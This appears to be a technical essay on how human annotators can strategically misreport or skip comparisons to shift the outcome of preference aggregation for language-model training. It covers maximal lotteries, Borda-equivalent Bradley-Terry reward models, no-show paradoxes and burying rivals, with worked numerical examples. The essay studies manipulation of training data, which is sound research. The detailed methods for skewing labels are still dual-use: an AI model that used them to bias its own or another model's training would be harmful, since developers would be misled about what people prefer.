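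The scheme backfires if too many annotators lie. At 1,500 liars, b and c tie, so the maximal lottery is no longer unique. It can be any mixture of b and c with at least half the probability on c. With one more liar, c beats both rivals and wins outright. The lottery's value to each bloc member then drops from almost (1 + t)/2 to t. Since 2,000 annotators hold the ranking b, c, a, more than a quarter of them have to stay honest for the others to get the best result. A bloc that cannot count its members would be wise to stop well short of 30%.

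The other groups may also be strategic. Suppose all 5,000 annotators follow the advice above and swap their top two responses. This reverses every reported majority, so b beats a by 3,000, a beats c by 1,000 and c beats b by 1,000. The lottery gives c probability 3/5 and the other two 1/5 each. The 2,000 annotators who rank a, b, c are now sure to be worse off than under honest reporting, while both other groups are sure to be better off. Each lie would have helped the group telling it if the others had been honest, but the a, b, c group loses more from the others' lies than it gains from its own.

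A lone liar's influence depends on the size of the margins in the cycle, not on the number of annotators. Adding 2,498 pairs whose members hold exactly opposite rankings to the original five annotators brings the total to 5,001. Each pair cancels out in every comparison, so the margins are still 1, 3 and 1, and one lie still moves the lottery from 3/5, 1/5, 1/5 to 1/3 each. Opposed camps of nearly equal size can leave narrow margins even in a very large data set.

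### Sure gains under every version of the rule

The medical example relies on the size of b's lead over c, so it does not apply to the majority-only lottery, which treats leads of 3 and 1 alike. But Brandl and colleagues prove that every rule in Fishburn's family allows a sure gain in some profile. For rankings without ties, their theorem holds for any odd number of voters, starting at three, and for four or more alternatives. The smallest case has three annotators and four responses, which have no medical meaning here.

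| Annotator | Truthful ranking | Report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | a, d, c, b | a, d, c, b |
| 2 | c, b, a, d | c, b, a, d |
| 3 | b, d, a, c | b, d, c, a |

Under the truthful rankings, b beats a, a beats c and c beats b, each by two votes to one. The fourth response, d, beats c but loses to a and b. The lottery gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each and d probability 0. Annotator 3 then swaps their two lowest responses, a and c. As a result, c now beats a, and a beats only d. The lottery now follows the cycle in which b beats d, d beats c and c beats b, and gives b, c and d probability 1/3 each.

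For annotator 3, the new lottery replaces a, their third choice, with d, their second. Nothing else changes, so the gain is sure. All the margins in this example are 1 before and after the lie, and every version of the maximal lottery treats a margin of 1 in the same way, so no choice of function for weighing the majorities can prevent this manipulation. One swap at the bottom of one ranking is enough to replace a response that the model gave a third of the time with one that it never gave.

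If annotators can be indifferent, three responses are enough for one lie to create a cycle. Suppose one annotator ranks a, b, c, another ranks c, a, b, and a third likes b best and is indifferent between a and c. Then a beats b, b beats c, and a and c tie. Any maximal lottery puts at least half the probability on a, the rest on c, and none on b. If the third annotator claims to prefer c to a, then c beats a, which completes a cycle, and b gets probability 1/3. The lie can't hurt them, because they are indifferent between a and c. An annotation form with no option for a tie would force this annotator to choose between a and c, and they would have a reason to choose c.

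These results show only that vulnerable profiles exist, and such profiles might be rare. A second theorem by Brandl and colleagues is more worrying for the margin-based lottery. It shows that some voter has a sure gain from lying in every profile where each possible ranking occurs at least once and no response is a weak Condorcet winner (each response loses to at least one other). The theorem also holds for any other version of the lottery in which larger majorities always count for more.

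Brandl and colleagues omit the proof for lack of space, but the case of three responses follows from what came before. If each of the three responses loses to another, the majorities form a cycle. If all six rankings occur, some annotator's ranking runs against that cycle, and that annotator gains by swapping their bottom two responses.

Some condition of this kind is necessary. With three annotators, one for each of the rankings a, b, c and b, c, a and c, a, b, the majorities form a cycle but nobody has a sure gain from lying. Every ranking follows the order of the cycle, and every margin is 1, so any lie that changes the result creates a Condorcet winner. At best, a liar can replace the even lottery with their second choice for certain.

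Brandt and colleagues report that a lone voter can manipulate the margin-based lottery for a PC gain in most profiles without a weak Condorcet winner. Sure gains also arise under rules other than maximal lotteries. Brandt and Lederer prove that they arise under every rule that uses only the pairwise majority comparisons, treats all alternatives alike and never returns an alternative that all voters rank below some other one. A developer who collects only comparisons can hardly give up the second and third properties, so there will always be some profile in which an annotator gains by lying.

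### How often a random profile can be manipulated

Brandl and colleagues also ran simulations to find out how common such profiles are. They drew profiles from the impartial anonymous culture model, in which a profile is a tally of how many voters hold each ranking, and every possible tally is equally likely. No ranking had ties, and the number of voters was always odd. With 100,000 profiles for each combination, a Condorcet winner appeared at the following rates.

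| Number of responses | 5 voters | 51 voters | 501 voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 80.3% | 75.5% | 75.2% |
| 11 | 57.7% | 49.1% | 48.3% |
| 21 | 41.7% | 31.8% | 30.9% |

The chance of a cycle depends far more on the number of responses than on the number of voters. In this model, a developer who compares 21 candidate responses to a prompt would face a cycle about 70% of the time.

In most profiles without a Condorcet winner, the margin-based lottery spreads its probability over exactly three responses. With five responses and 501 voters, this happens in 24.5% of all profiles, which is nearly all of the 24.8% without a Condorcet winner. With 21 responses, it happens in 47.8% of all profiles, or about two thirds of those without a Condorcet winner. The formula for three responses then gives the probabilities, and the advice on which comparison to falsify applies to those three, as long as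 the lie doesn't add a fourth response to the lottery.

To test manipulation, Brandl and colleagues used smaller profiles, with three to six alternatives and up to 29 voters. They drew 2,000 profiles for each combination of the two and tried every false ranking for every type of voter. They counted a profile as manipulable if any false ranking brought a sure gain. For the margin-based lottery, the share of manipulable profiles quickly approached the share without a Condorcet winner, which is about a quarter with five alternatives.

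The theorem about diverse profiles predicts this result for very large electorates, in which every ranking is likely to occur. But five alternatives can be ranked in 120 ways, and 29 voters can hold at most 29 of those rankings. None of the simulated profiles with five alternatives met the theorem's condition, yet the share of manipulable ones came close to its limit. So in practice, a cycle alone is nearly enough to give somebody a sure gain.

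In the same test with five alternatives, the majority-only lottery had a much smaller share of manipulable profiles than the margin-based lottery, and its share fell as the number of voters grew. One person can change this lottery only by overturning a one-vote majority, and such narrow majorities become rare in larger electorates.

With three responses and an odd number of annotators, a lone liar cannot even make a PC gain under the majority-only lottery. This lottery returns the Condorcet winner if there is one and otherwise gives each response probability 1/3. The previous section explained why a lone liar cannot make a PC gain by removing or creating a Condorcet winner. Moving from one cycle to another leaves the probabilities unchanged. Brandt and colleagues trace this rule to Richard Potthoff, who proposed it in 1970 to make voting among three alternatives strategyproof.

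Brandl and colleagues regard these percentages as upper bounds, because models of this type are known to produce fewer Condorcet winners than real elections do. *Practical Preferential Voting Rules* (Brandt, 2018) cites an analysis of 36 real elections, all of which had a Condorcet winner, and a review of 37 empirical studies that found cycles possible but not widespread. That evidence comes from people voting on candidates or policies, so it is only indirect evidence about annotators comparing a dozen machine-written answers, some of which may hardly differ.

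The percentages also don't measure the size of the gain. A profile with 5,000 annotators in which one lie moves 0.0002 of probability would count as manipulable, just like the five-annotator example. The test detects only sure gains by one voter, so it misses coalitions and annotators who would profit because of their particular utilities. The true rates are higher if these two groups are included.

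### What the majority-only lottery gives up

The majority-only lottery resists lies because it discards most of the information in annotators' reports, whether or not they are honest. Brandl and colleagues illustrate this drawback with an example of 100 voters.

| Number of voters | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49 | c | a | b |
| 48 | a | b | c |
| 3 | b | c | a |

Here a beats b by 94 votes, b beats c by 2 and c beats a by 4. The majority-only lottery ignores the size of these margins, so it treats the three responses as a symmetric cycle and gives each probability 1/3. A model trained toward it would return b a third of the time, although 97 of the 100 voters prefer a to b. The margin-based lottery gives c probability 0.94, b 0.04 and a 0.02. Most deterministic rules would choose c, while a has the highest Borda score. According to Brandl and colleagues, no reasonable deterministic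 rule would choose b.

When the majority-only lottery does change, it can also change sharply. Suppose two of the three voters in the last row, who like b best and a least, report c, b, a. Then c beats b by 2 and becomes the Condorcet winner. The majority-only lottery goes from an even split to c for certain, so two people have moved two thirds of the probability. The margin-based lottery only raises c from 0.94 to 1. If b is worth 1 to these two voters and a is worth 0, they gain from lying under the majority-only lottery when c is worth more than 1/2. Under the margin-based lottery, c must be worth more than 2/3, and the gain is always less than 0.02.

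The same difference appears in the profile with 5,000 annotators. The majority-only lottery starts with probability 1/3 on each option and stays there while the bloc grows to 10% or 20% of all annotators. Past 30%, all the probability moves to c. Reducing each pair's labels to the majority verdict would make small blocs powerless, but a bloc large enough to tip a majority would shift the whole lottery at once.

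The other known defect of the majority-only lottery, that it may return a result that every voter would surely gain by changing, seems to matter less. Brandl and colleagues found no case of this in their simulations and suspect that it may never arise in practice. Even splits like the one for these 100 voters arise much more easily. With three responses and an odd number of voters, the majority-only lottery produces an even split whenever there is a cycle, however one-sided some of the majorities are.

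## Staying away, or skipping one comparison

Every manipulation so far requires an annotator to state a false preference. An annotator can also abstain, either by not taking part at all or by leaving one comparison blank. *Incentives for Participation and Abstention in Probabilistic Social Choice* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2015) gives two reasons why abstention may be the more serious problem. First, finding a useful lie can be computationally hard, while deciding whether to abstain only requires computing the outcome with and without one's own ballot. Second, people who consider lying wrong may see nothing wrong with abstaining.

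### The no-show paradox

In 1983 Peter Fishburn and Steven Brams noticed that under the single transferable vote, a method that eliminates candidates one by one, some voters get a better result by not voting. They called this the no-show paradox. In *Condorcet's Principle Implies the No Show Paradox*, Moulin (1988) proved that with at least four alternatives and at least 25 voters, every deterministic rule that selects Condorcet winners rewards abstention in some profile. With three alternatives or fewer, some of these rules avoid the paradox.

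Brandt, Geist and Peters (2016), in *Optimal Bounds for the No-Show Paradox via SAT Solving*, found that the exact number of voters is 12, using a program that checks whether logical formulas can all be true together. For four alternatives and up to 11 voters, the program produced a rule without the paradox, written as a table with 1,204,215 entries. For 12 voters, it found a contradiction short enough to follow by hand, with an argument that starts from ten voters.

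| Number of voters | Ranking |
|---|---|
| 2 | a, b, d, c |
| 2 | d, c, a, b |
| 3 | b, d, c, a |
| 3 | c, a, b, d |

Suppose a deterministic rule selects Condorcet winners and never rewards abstention. Swapping a with d and b with c leaves the profile unchanged, so it is enough to consider the case where the rule picks a or b. Now suppose two voters who rank a, b, c, d join. Joining must not hurt them, so the winner is still a or b.

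- If a wins, let two of the voters who rank b, d, c, a leave. Since a is their last choice, any other winner would reward them for leaving, so a must still win. Then let a voter who ranks a, c, d, b join. Their favourite is already winning and must go on winning, but c now beats every other alternative by one vote.
- If b wins, let one voter who ranks d, c, a, b leave. This cannot change the winner, because b is their last choice. Then let two voters who rank c, a, b, d leave, after which the winner must be b or d. If it is b, let two voters who rank b, a, d, c join: b must still win, but a is now the Condorcet winner. If it is d, let one voter who ranks a, b, c, d leave and three who rank d, c, b, a join: d must still win, but b is now the Condorcet winner.

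Every branch ends in a contradiction, and the electorate never exceeds 12. The paradox also has stronger forms. Duddy (2014), in *Condorcet's Principle and the Strong No-Show Paradoxes*, found that when voters can report ties and there are four or more candidates, every rule that selects Condorcet winners sometimes makes a candidate lose because one more voter ranks it first, and sometimes makes a candidate win because one more voter ranks it last.

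### How the maximal lottery escapes

The maximal lottery selects Condorcet winners too, but it is not deterministic. *Welfare Maximization Entices Participation* (Brandl, Brandt and Hofbauer, 2019) proved that under this rule no annotator has a PC gain from abstaining.

Let N be the set of all annotators and S a group that is thinking of staying away. Let p be the lottery with everyone present and p′ the lottery without S. For each annotator i, let φᵢ(p, p′) be the probability that p yields the better of two side-by-side draws minus the probability that p′ does. Adding these numbers over a set of annotators gives the average margin of p against p′ among them, because each annotator who prefers x to y adds 1 to the margin of x over y. Now p does not lose to p′ when everyone is counted, and p′ does not lose to p among those who remain:

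- Σ φᵢ(p, p′) over all of N is at least 0,
- Σ φᵢ(p, p′) over N without S is at most 0.

Subtracting the second sum from the first leaves

Σ φᵢ(p, p′) over S ≥ 0.

If S is a single annotator, they have no PC gain from staying away. If S is a group, its members cannot all have a PC gain, so they cannot all have a sure gain either, though one member may gain while another loses. Annotators with the same ranking have equal φᵢ, so a like-minded bloc of any size has no PC gain from abstaining. The margin-based lottery protects less well against lies, since a large enough like-minded bloc can sometimes make a PC gain by burying a Condorcet winner.

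If one annotator leaves an odd-sized group, there may be several maximal lotteries. The proof holds whichever of them the rule returns. Brandl and Brandt (2026) point out in *Consistent Probabilistic Social Choice Revisited* that adding any one ranking to such a tied profile leaves exactly one maximal lottery.

The argument depends on adding and subtracting margins, which is impossible once a developer has reduced them to majority verdicts. Suppose that b beats d, d beats c, c beats b, b beats a and a beats d, each by 3, while c beats a by 1. The majority-only lottery gives b, c and d probability 1/3 each. Let two annotators who rank b, d, a, c join. They reverse only the majority between a and c, and the lottery then gives a, b and c probability 1/3 each. By joining, they have exchanged a 1/3 chance of their second choice for the same chance of their third, which is a sure loss. Brandl and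 colleagues (2015) prove that, with four or more alternatives and ties allowed in the rankings, a single voter can make a sure gain by abstaining in some profile under every rule that depends only on the direction of majorities, treats the alternatives alike and never returns a dominated one. The majority-only lottery is such a rule, so although it resists lies, annotators can sometimes gain by abstaining.

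The participation theorem has a converse. A rule is homogeneous if copying the whole electorate several times does not change the result. Brandl and colleagues (2019) prove that any homogeneous rule returns maximal lotteries if it selects Condorcet winners and satisfies the inequality above for all groups.

To see why, suppose that such a rule returns a lottery p that loses to some response x by an average margin of c. Copying the electorate k times leaves p in place. Suppose we then add k reversed copies of each original ranking and one more annotator who ranks x first. The reversed rankings cancel the originals, so x beats every other response by one vote and the rule must return x. But the annotators with reversed rankings together prefer p to x by k · c, while the last annotator prefers x to p by at most 1. For large k, the newcomers would on balance have done better to stay away.

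The converse requires the summed form of the inequality. For example, a rule that returns the Condorcet winner if there is one, and otherwise an even lottery over all responses, never lets a whole group get guaranteed gains by abstaining, yet it is not a maximal lottery.

### Annotators who still do better by staying away

An annotator can gain expected utility without a PC gain. Brandl and colleagues illustrate their theorem with three annotators who rank a, b, c; b, c, a; and c, a, b. If the first leaves, every mixture of b and c is maximal, so the outcome for that annotator depends on how the rule breaks the tie. Having three annotators with each ranking avoids the tie. The figures below for this larger electorate come from the formula for cycles of three, not from the literature.

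With three annotators for each of the rankings abc, bca and cab, a beats b, b beats c and c beats a by 3 votes each, and the lottery gives each response probability 1/3. If one annotator with ranking abc stays away, the first two margins fall to 2 and the third rises to 4. The lottery then puts 1/4 on a, 1/2 on b and 1/4 on c. When one response is drawn from each lottery, each lottery yields the better response with probability 1/3, so an annotator with PC preferences is indifferent between them. But if a is worth 1 to the annotator, b is worth 0.8 and c is worth 0, staying away raises their expected utility from 0.60 to 0.65. With a and c fixed at those values, staying away raises expected utility whenever b is worth more than 1/2. This happens because the annotator's honest ranking reduces c's lead over a, and a larger lead makes b more likely.

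For an annotator whose ranking runs against the cycle, the effect is reversed. If a tenth annotator who ranks a, c, b joins the original nine, the margins become 4, 2 and 2, and the lottery gives a and b probability 1/4 each and c probability 1/2. Taking part has made this annotator's first choice, a, less likely. They gain from it if their second choice, c, is worth more than 1/2, and lose if it is worth less.

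The PC ties in these examples arise because, in a cycle of three responses, the lottery neither wins nor loses on average against any of them. So when the same cycle exists with and without the annotator, both inequalities in the proof are equalities, and φ is exactly 0. The lottery still changes, and a PC tie between two different lotteries is neither a sure gain nor a sure loss. Every ranking is therefore compatible with utilities that make abstention the better choice.

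One person's gain from leaving shrinks quickly as the number of annotators grows. With 3,000 annotators for each ranking, a single departure raises the expected utility of someone who values b at 0.8 by about 0.00004. A bloc can gain much more. If 1,000 of the annotators who rank a, b, c leave, the lottery again gives a, b and c probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. If 2,999 leave, the model gives b almost every time, and their expected utility rises from 0.6 to nearly 0.8. If the last one leaves too, b and c tie, and the rule may return c, which they like least.

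To remove these cases, another rule would have to satisfy strong participation, which means that no voter can gain expected utility by staying away. Brandt, Geist and Peters prove that no rule that selects Condorcet winners, with or without chance, satisfies it for 12 or more voters and four or more alternatives. Their argument reuses the contradiction above, with "wins" replaced by "has positive probability". Under strong participation, a voter who joins cannot reduce the chance of getting one of their top few alternatives, so if one of these had a positive probability before, at least one must have a positive probability afterwards. The steps in which voters leave work in the same way from the bottom of the ranking. A rule that selects Condorcet winners can satisfy strong participation with four alternatives and up to 11 voters, and also with three alternatives, by Moulin's positive result.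 A designer could therefore in principle avoid the maximal lottery's failure with nine annotators and three responses by using a different rule.

### Strict participation

An annotator who loses nothing by taking part may still see no reason to do so. Strict participation would give them a reason whenever an improvement is possible. Maximal lotteries fail strict participation in the most ordinary situation, where a Condorcet winner leads every rival by at least two votes, because one extra ranking changes nothing. They also fail it in a cycle of three that remains after the newcomer joins, where the newcomer's PC comparison is a tie.

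Brandt and colleagues prove that this failure is hard to avoid. A lottery is PC-efficient if no other lottery gives some annotator a PC gain without giving another a PC loss. With four or more alternatives, no rule that treats annotators alike and alternatives alike can be PC-efficient and satisfy strict participation under PC preferences. Their proof starts with ten annotators. Six rank a first and between them hold every order of b, c and d. Two rank b first and a second, two rank c first and a second, and each of these pairs splits over the order of the remaining two alternatives. Because b and c are in symmetrical positions, the rule must give them equal probability, and the only PC-efficient lottery that does so picks a for certain.

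If a voter who ranks d, a, b, c now joins, the rule must give d more probability than b and c together to make them strictly better off. If another voter who ranks d, a, c, b then joins, b, c and d become symmetrical, and efficiency again requires choosing a with certainty. But the second newcomer preferred the previous lottery, in which d was more likely than b and c together, so they would have done better to stay away.

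For three alternatives, the same paper constructs a rule that meets all the conditions. Random dictatorship satisfies strict participation for any number of alternatives but is not PC-efficient. For paid annotation, I would not count the failure of strict participation as a serious objection to maximal lotteries, since a fee can give annotators a reason to take part.

### Skipping a single comparison

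Annotators rarely submit full rankings. They answer comparisons one at a time and can leave some blank. Aziz (2016), in *Participation Incentives in Randomized Social Choice*, notes that under almost all reasonable rules, reporting complete indifference amounts to not voting. Skipping one comparison is a partial version of this, because it counts as a tie for that pair and leaves the annotator's other answers in place. The calculations below are again not taken from the literature.

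In the five-annotator cycle, a beats b by 1, b beats c by 3 and c beats a by 1, so the lottery gives a, b and c probabilities of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Suppose an annotator who ranks b, c, a skips the comparison of b with c and answers the others truthfully. The lead of b over c falls from 3 to 2, and the lottery becomes 1/2, 1/4, 1/4. This is a sure gain for the annotator, because their favourite is now more likely and their last choice less likely. Claiming to prefer c to b would have helped them more, giving each response 1/3, but skipping requires no false statement.

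This does not contradict the participation theorem, which applies only to the preferences an annotator reports. Its proof allows ties and does not require those preferences to be consistent. Suppose the platform assigns this annotator only the pair b and c, and the other answers produce margins of 1, 2 and 1. A truthful answer reports only that they prefer b to c. Judged by that preference alone, answering does no harm, because b and c remain equally likely. But the annotator also prefers both to a, which the data do not record. Answering raises the probability of a from 1/2 to 3/5, so they do better by not answering.

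In any cycle of three responses, each annotator has one pair they should skip whatever their utilities, and would also gain by falsifying, provided that their answer does not overturn or tie the majority. This pair is their top two responses if their ranking follows the cycle, and their bottom two otherwise. A platform that assigns each annotator one of the three pairs at random would therefore give about a third of them the pair they should skip.

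An annotator with access to all three pairs can choose which to judge. The next table lists some options for an annotator who ranks a, b, c in the earlier example with nine annotators.

| Comparisons answered | p(a) | p(b) | p(c) | Expected utility if b is worth 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0.60 |
| All except a–b | 3/8 | 3/8 | 1/4 | 0.68 |
| Only b–c | 1/3 | 4/9 | 2/9 | 0.69 |
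| Only a–b | 2/9 | 4/9 | 1/3 | 0.58 |
| None | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/4 | 0.65 |

Either skipping a–b or answering only b–c is a sure gain over answering everything. Answering only b–c is the better of the two if b is worth more than 0.6. An annotator who benefits from abstaining completely can still do better with another choice.

Widespread skipping can also mislead the developer about what annotators prefer, even when every recorded comparison is truthful. If all five annotators in the medical example skip the comparison of their top two responses, the hedged answer beats both the full answer and the refusal by two votes to one. It therefore becomes the Condorcet winner, even though three of the five annotators prefer the full answer to it.

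### When a model learns win rates pair by pair

The proof of the participation theorem also requires an annotator's answers to have the same weight in every contest. Full rankings guarantee this, because the win rates used in Nash learning are then the margins all divided by the same number. With sparse labels, an idealized model that reproduces the observed rates divides each margin by the number of people who answered that pair, so one more answer changes the win rate much more when the pair has few answers than when it has many.

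Suppose that three people have compared a with b, and two of them prefer a. Another 300 have compared b with c, and 200 of them prefer b. A further 300 have compared c with a, and 200 of them prefer c. Every win rate along the cycle is 2/3, so the lottery gives each option probability 1/3. An annotator who ranks a, b, c then answers all three comparisons truthfully. The win rate of a over b rises to 3/4, while the other two barely change. The lottery becomes roughly 0.29 on a, 0.28 on b and 0.43 on c. The annotator is sure to be worse off than if they had stayed away, so even the weakest form of participation fails.

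Using raw margins in the game would restore the theorem. But the margins before the annotator arrives are 1, 100 and 100, so the lottery would give c a probability of 1/201 only because few people compared a with b. It would be better to collect the same number of answers for every pair. The common divisor then drops out again for annotators who answer all the pairs, though those who see only one pair still have no protection.

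*Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) applies maximal lotteries to win rates between AI models and finds that a different mix of evaluators can shift the lottery even when every majority still favors the same model. It proposes a robust version that optimizes the worst case over a set of plausible mixes. Strategic skipping is harder to allow for than a change in the evaluators as a whole, because it changes the mix separately for each pair. A neural preference model also generalizes across pairs and prompts, so a missing label would affect its estimates less predictably than this arithmetic suggests.

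### Participation under Borda scores

If annotators report full rankings, the Borda rule satisfies the strong form of participation, unlike the maximal lottery. When an annotator joins, one response gains on another only if the annotator ranks it higher. So if their arrival changes the winner, they prefer the new winner to the old one. Brandl and colleagues (2015) prove this for the version that draws at random among tied winners. The impossibility for 12 voters does not apply, because the Borda rule sometimes fails to choose a Condorcet winner.

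This protection, too, disappears when annotators can skip single comparisons. Suppose two annotators rank a, c, b, one ranks c, a, b and one ranks b, c, a. If they answer every comparison, a and c tie for the highest average win rate, at 5/8, and a coin flip decides between them. If the annotator who ranks b first skips the comparison of b with c, the win rate of c against b rises from 3/4 to 1, and c wins outright. That annotator is then certain to get their second choice, instead of having an even chance of getting their last.

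## Burying a rival under a Borda-style reward model

Under the Borda rule, an annotator never does worse by submitting a full and honest ranking than by staying away. But annotators can gain by burying their favourite's strongest rival, which is the rule's best-known weakness. This weakness carries over to standard RLHF, because under ideal conditions its reward model ranks responses exactly as the Borda rule does.

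### Why Bradley–Terry rewards follow Borda scores

Take one prompt with m candidate responses, and let P(x, y) be the share of annotators who prefer x to y. A Bradley–Terry model gives each response a score r and predicts that a share σ(r(x) − r(y)) of annotators prefers x to y. The function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)) rises from 0 to 1 as t grows. Training looks for the scores that minimize the loss

L = − Σ P(x, y) · log σ(r(x) − r(y)),

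where the sum runs over all ordered pairs of different responses. At the minimum, a small change in any one score leaves the loss unchanged. Differentiating by r(x) turns this into one equation for each response x:

Σ P(x, y) = Σ σ(r(x) − r(y)), summed over all y other than x.

The left side is the Borda score of x multiplied by m − 1. Adding 1/2, which equals σ(0), the predicted result of x against itself, to both sides turns the right side into f(r(x)), where f(t) is the sum of σ(t − r(y)) over all m responses y. The function f is the same for every response and always increases, so one response has a higher reward than another exactly when it has a higher Borda score. Halpern and colleagues give this proof in a slightly more general form and trace the equation back to a paper on tournaments by Ernst Zermelo.

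The proof assumes that the data are plentiful enough to reveal the true win rates and that training can adjust each response's score independently of the others. It also assumes that the developer compares all pairs equally often, or at least draws both responses in each pair independently from the same distribution. In the second case, the Borda score is the average win rate against a response drawn from that distribution. If one response faces mostly strong opponents and another mostly weak ones, the function f differs between the two responses and the equivalence can fail.

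Finally, the loss must have a minimum. It has none if all annotators prefer every response in one group to every response outside it, because moving the two groups' scores further apart always improves the fit. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) adds a small penalty on the squares of the scores to rule this out. The penalty adds a multiple of r(x) to the right side of the equation. That side still increases with r(x), so the scores still rank responses by Borda score.

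### One annotator buries a rival

Suppose three annotators rank four responses a, b, c, d and two rank them b, a, c, d. The usual Borda count gives a response 3 points for each first place, 2 for each second and 1 for each third. Dividing each total by 15 gives that response's average win rate. One of the two annotators who like b best then reports b, c, d, a. This example and its figures are not taken from the literature.

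| Response | Points with honest reports | Points after the lie |
|---|---|---|
| a | 13 | 11 |
| b | 12 | 12 |
| c | 5 | 6 |
| d | 0 | 1 |

The lie makes b the Borda winner. A Bradley–Terry model fitted to the new data gives b a reward 0.30 higher than a's, and so predicts that 57% of annotators prefer b to a, although only 40% do in the data.

The maximal lottery still selects a with certainty. After the lie, a beats b by three votes to two and beats both c and d by four to one, so it remains the Condorcet winner. Neither of the two annotators who rank b first could change this with any lie, since all five annotators honestly rank a above c and d.

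The liar answers truthfully about a against b but lies about a against c and a against d, and each lie takes one point from a. The Borda rule counts these points the same as points from the comparison of a with b. With honest reports, all five annotators prefer both a and b to c and d, so a and b gain equally from those comparisons, and a leads by its one-vote majority over b. For the maximal lottery, a only has to keep beating c and d, by any margin.

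The Borda score averages how a response does against all the responses the developer chose to compare, including ones that nobody wants, whereas a maximal lottery compares each response with the lottery itself. When that lottery picks a with certainty, another response can enter only if it at least ties with a.

Under the Borda rule, an annotator can shift the scores further by lying when there are more responses. With m responses, an annotator who ranks b first and a second gives b one point more than a. Moving a to last place raises this difference to m − 1 points, a gain of m − 2. Suppose 600 annotators rank a first and b second, 400 rank b first and a second, and all of them rank the remaining responses in the same order. Then a leads b by 200 points, however many responses there are.

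| Number of responses | Liars needed to make b win |
|---|---|
| 3 | 201 |
| 4 | 101 |
| 12 | 21 |
| 22 | 11 |

With maximal lotteries, a would still beat every other response by 600 votes to 400 even if all 400 lied in this way. Extra responses help the liars under Borda because they reduce the weight of the direct contest between a and b, which makes up only 1/(m − 1) of each one's average win rate.

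The extra responses can be paraphrases of one another. If c is the only bad response in the example with five annotators, the report b, c, a ties a and b at 7 points each. If a paraphrase of c is added to the comparisons, the same liar can make b win outright. Ariel Procaccia and others showed that Bradley–Terry training is sensitive to near-duplicates. Halpern and colleagues describe their remedy, which gives a response less weight in training when many similar responses surround it. Giving c and its paraphrase half the usual weight each would restore the tie. Exact copies do not affect maximal lotteries, but near-copies can.

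### Penalties, restricted rewards and majority labels

In practice, the model doesn't simply return the response with the highest reward. The KL penalty ties it to a base model, and the ideal result of training is

π(y) ∝ π_base(y) · e^(β · r(y)),

where β is larger when the penalty is weaker. The lie therefore changes the ratio between b and a by a limited factor. With honest labels and no penalty on the scores, the reward gap between a and b settles at log 1.5, while the scores of c and d fall without limit because everyone prefers a and b. The next table shows the result for a base model that gives all four responses equally often.

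| β | Share of b, honest labels | Share of b after the lie | Share of c and d after the lie |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 52% | 10% |
| 5 | 12% | 82% | 0.01% |
| 20 | 0.03% | 99.8% | 0% |

A strong penalty (small β) also increases the lie's downside for the liar. The false answers improve the standing of c and d, which the model never gave before and now gives a tenth of the time. If b is worth 1 to the liar and c and d are worth nothing, the lie benefits the liar at β = 1 only if a is worth less than about 0.53. At β = 5, it does so for practically any value of a below 1. The result also depends on the base model. If the base model gives a nine times as often as b, then at β = 1 the trained model still gives a almost seven times as often as b after the lie.

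Nash training with a penalty isn't completely immune to burying in this example either. Its policy gives c and d some probability, so a's win rates against them affect the result, but only in proportion to that probability.

Reducing each pair's labels to the majority's choice before fitting the reward model makes this lie ineffective. Halpern and colleagues point out that the reward model then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks responses by how many majority contests they win. In the example, a wins all three of its contests with or without the lie, so it still ranks first. But in a cycle of three, each response wins one contest and all three get the same reward. The trained model then produces them in the same proportions as the base model, so the annotators have no influence on the choice among them.

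A real reward model is a single network that scores all responses, so training cannot adjust each score separately. Its ranking can therefore differ from the Borda ranking, even when annotators agree. As an extreme case, suppose the reward must be a constant times the number of words. Three responses have 100, 200 and 1,000 words, and all annotators like the 200-word response best and the 1,000-word one least. The shorter response wins two of the three comparisons, and those two pairs also differ most in length, so training makes the constant negative. The 100-word response then gets the highest reward, although all annotators prefer the 200-word one.

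Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Luise Ge and others that such failures are possible for linear reward models under a broad class of convex losses, and later work extends it to richer models. A liar can no longer calculate the effect of a false label from Borda points. In the length example, reversing one label changes the slope of the loss in proportion to the difference in length between the two responses. An annotator who wants shorter answers would therefore gain most from false labels on pairs of very unequal length, whether or not their favourite is in the pair.

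### The warning about annotators' incentives

Siththaranjan and colleagues studied "hidden context", meaning anything that affects a label but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity. They proved that standard preference learning combines different annotators' labels by Borda count. They conclude that this gives annotators an incentive to misreport their preferences to influence the model, which they call a vulnerability in the deployment of RLHF.

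The paper supports this conclusion with the theorem and a citation of the philosopher Michael Dummett for the known result that Borda voters may gain by lying. It contains no example of an annotator gaining by lying, no estimate of the possible gain and no experiment with strategic annotators. The more cautious wording in its main text, that participants "may have an incentive", fits the evidence better, because an annotator whose favourite already wins has nothing to gain, and an annotator who wants to bury the main rival has to know which response it is.

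Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a remedy for a different problem. Their reward model estimates a range of possible scores for each response, and cautious training optimizes the low end of that range. In their tests on chatbot data, this made the reward model less likely to favour responses to jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer. Cautious training would probably backfire against burying, because an annotator who falsely ranks a last creates disagreement about a, and cautious training penalizes responses that annotators disagree about.

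Later work has mostly used the theorem and left the incentive problem open. The 2026 survey by Halpern and colleagues uses the Borda equivalence to study near-duplicates, unanimity and welfare. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) also describes preference learning as an implicit Borda count, and its 18 open problems include some on incentive guarantees and robustness to strategic manipulation. Other researchers have analysed how a single strategic labeler can affect reward learning, and their result is discussed below with the training methods.

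### Where the Borda rule resists better

The burying example has a Condorcet winner, the situation most favourable to maximal lotteries. In a cycle, the comparison can favour Borda instead. In the medical profile, two annotators rank a > b > c, two rank b > c > a, and one ranks c > a > b. The Borda points are 5 for a, 6 for b and 4 for c, so b wins.

The annotator who ranks c, a, b can report a, c, b, which raises a to 6 points and ties it with b. The model then returns a and b in the base model's proportions. This is a sure gain for the annotator, because some of the probability moves from their last choice to their second. An annotator who ranks a, b, c can bury b below c and produce a tie among all three responses. If the base model gives the three equal probability, this helps the annotator when they value b less than half as much as a, counting c as 0. Under the maximal lottery, the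 annotators with a sure gain from lying are instead the two who rank b, c, a, whose favourite is the Borda winner.

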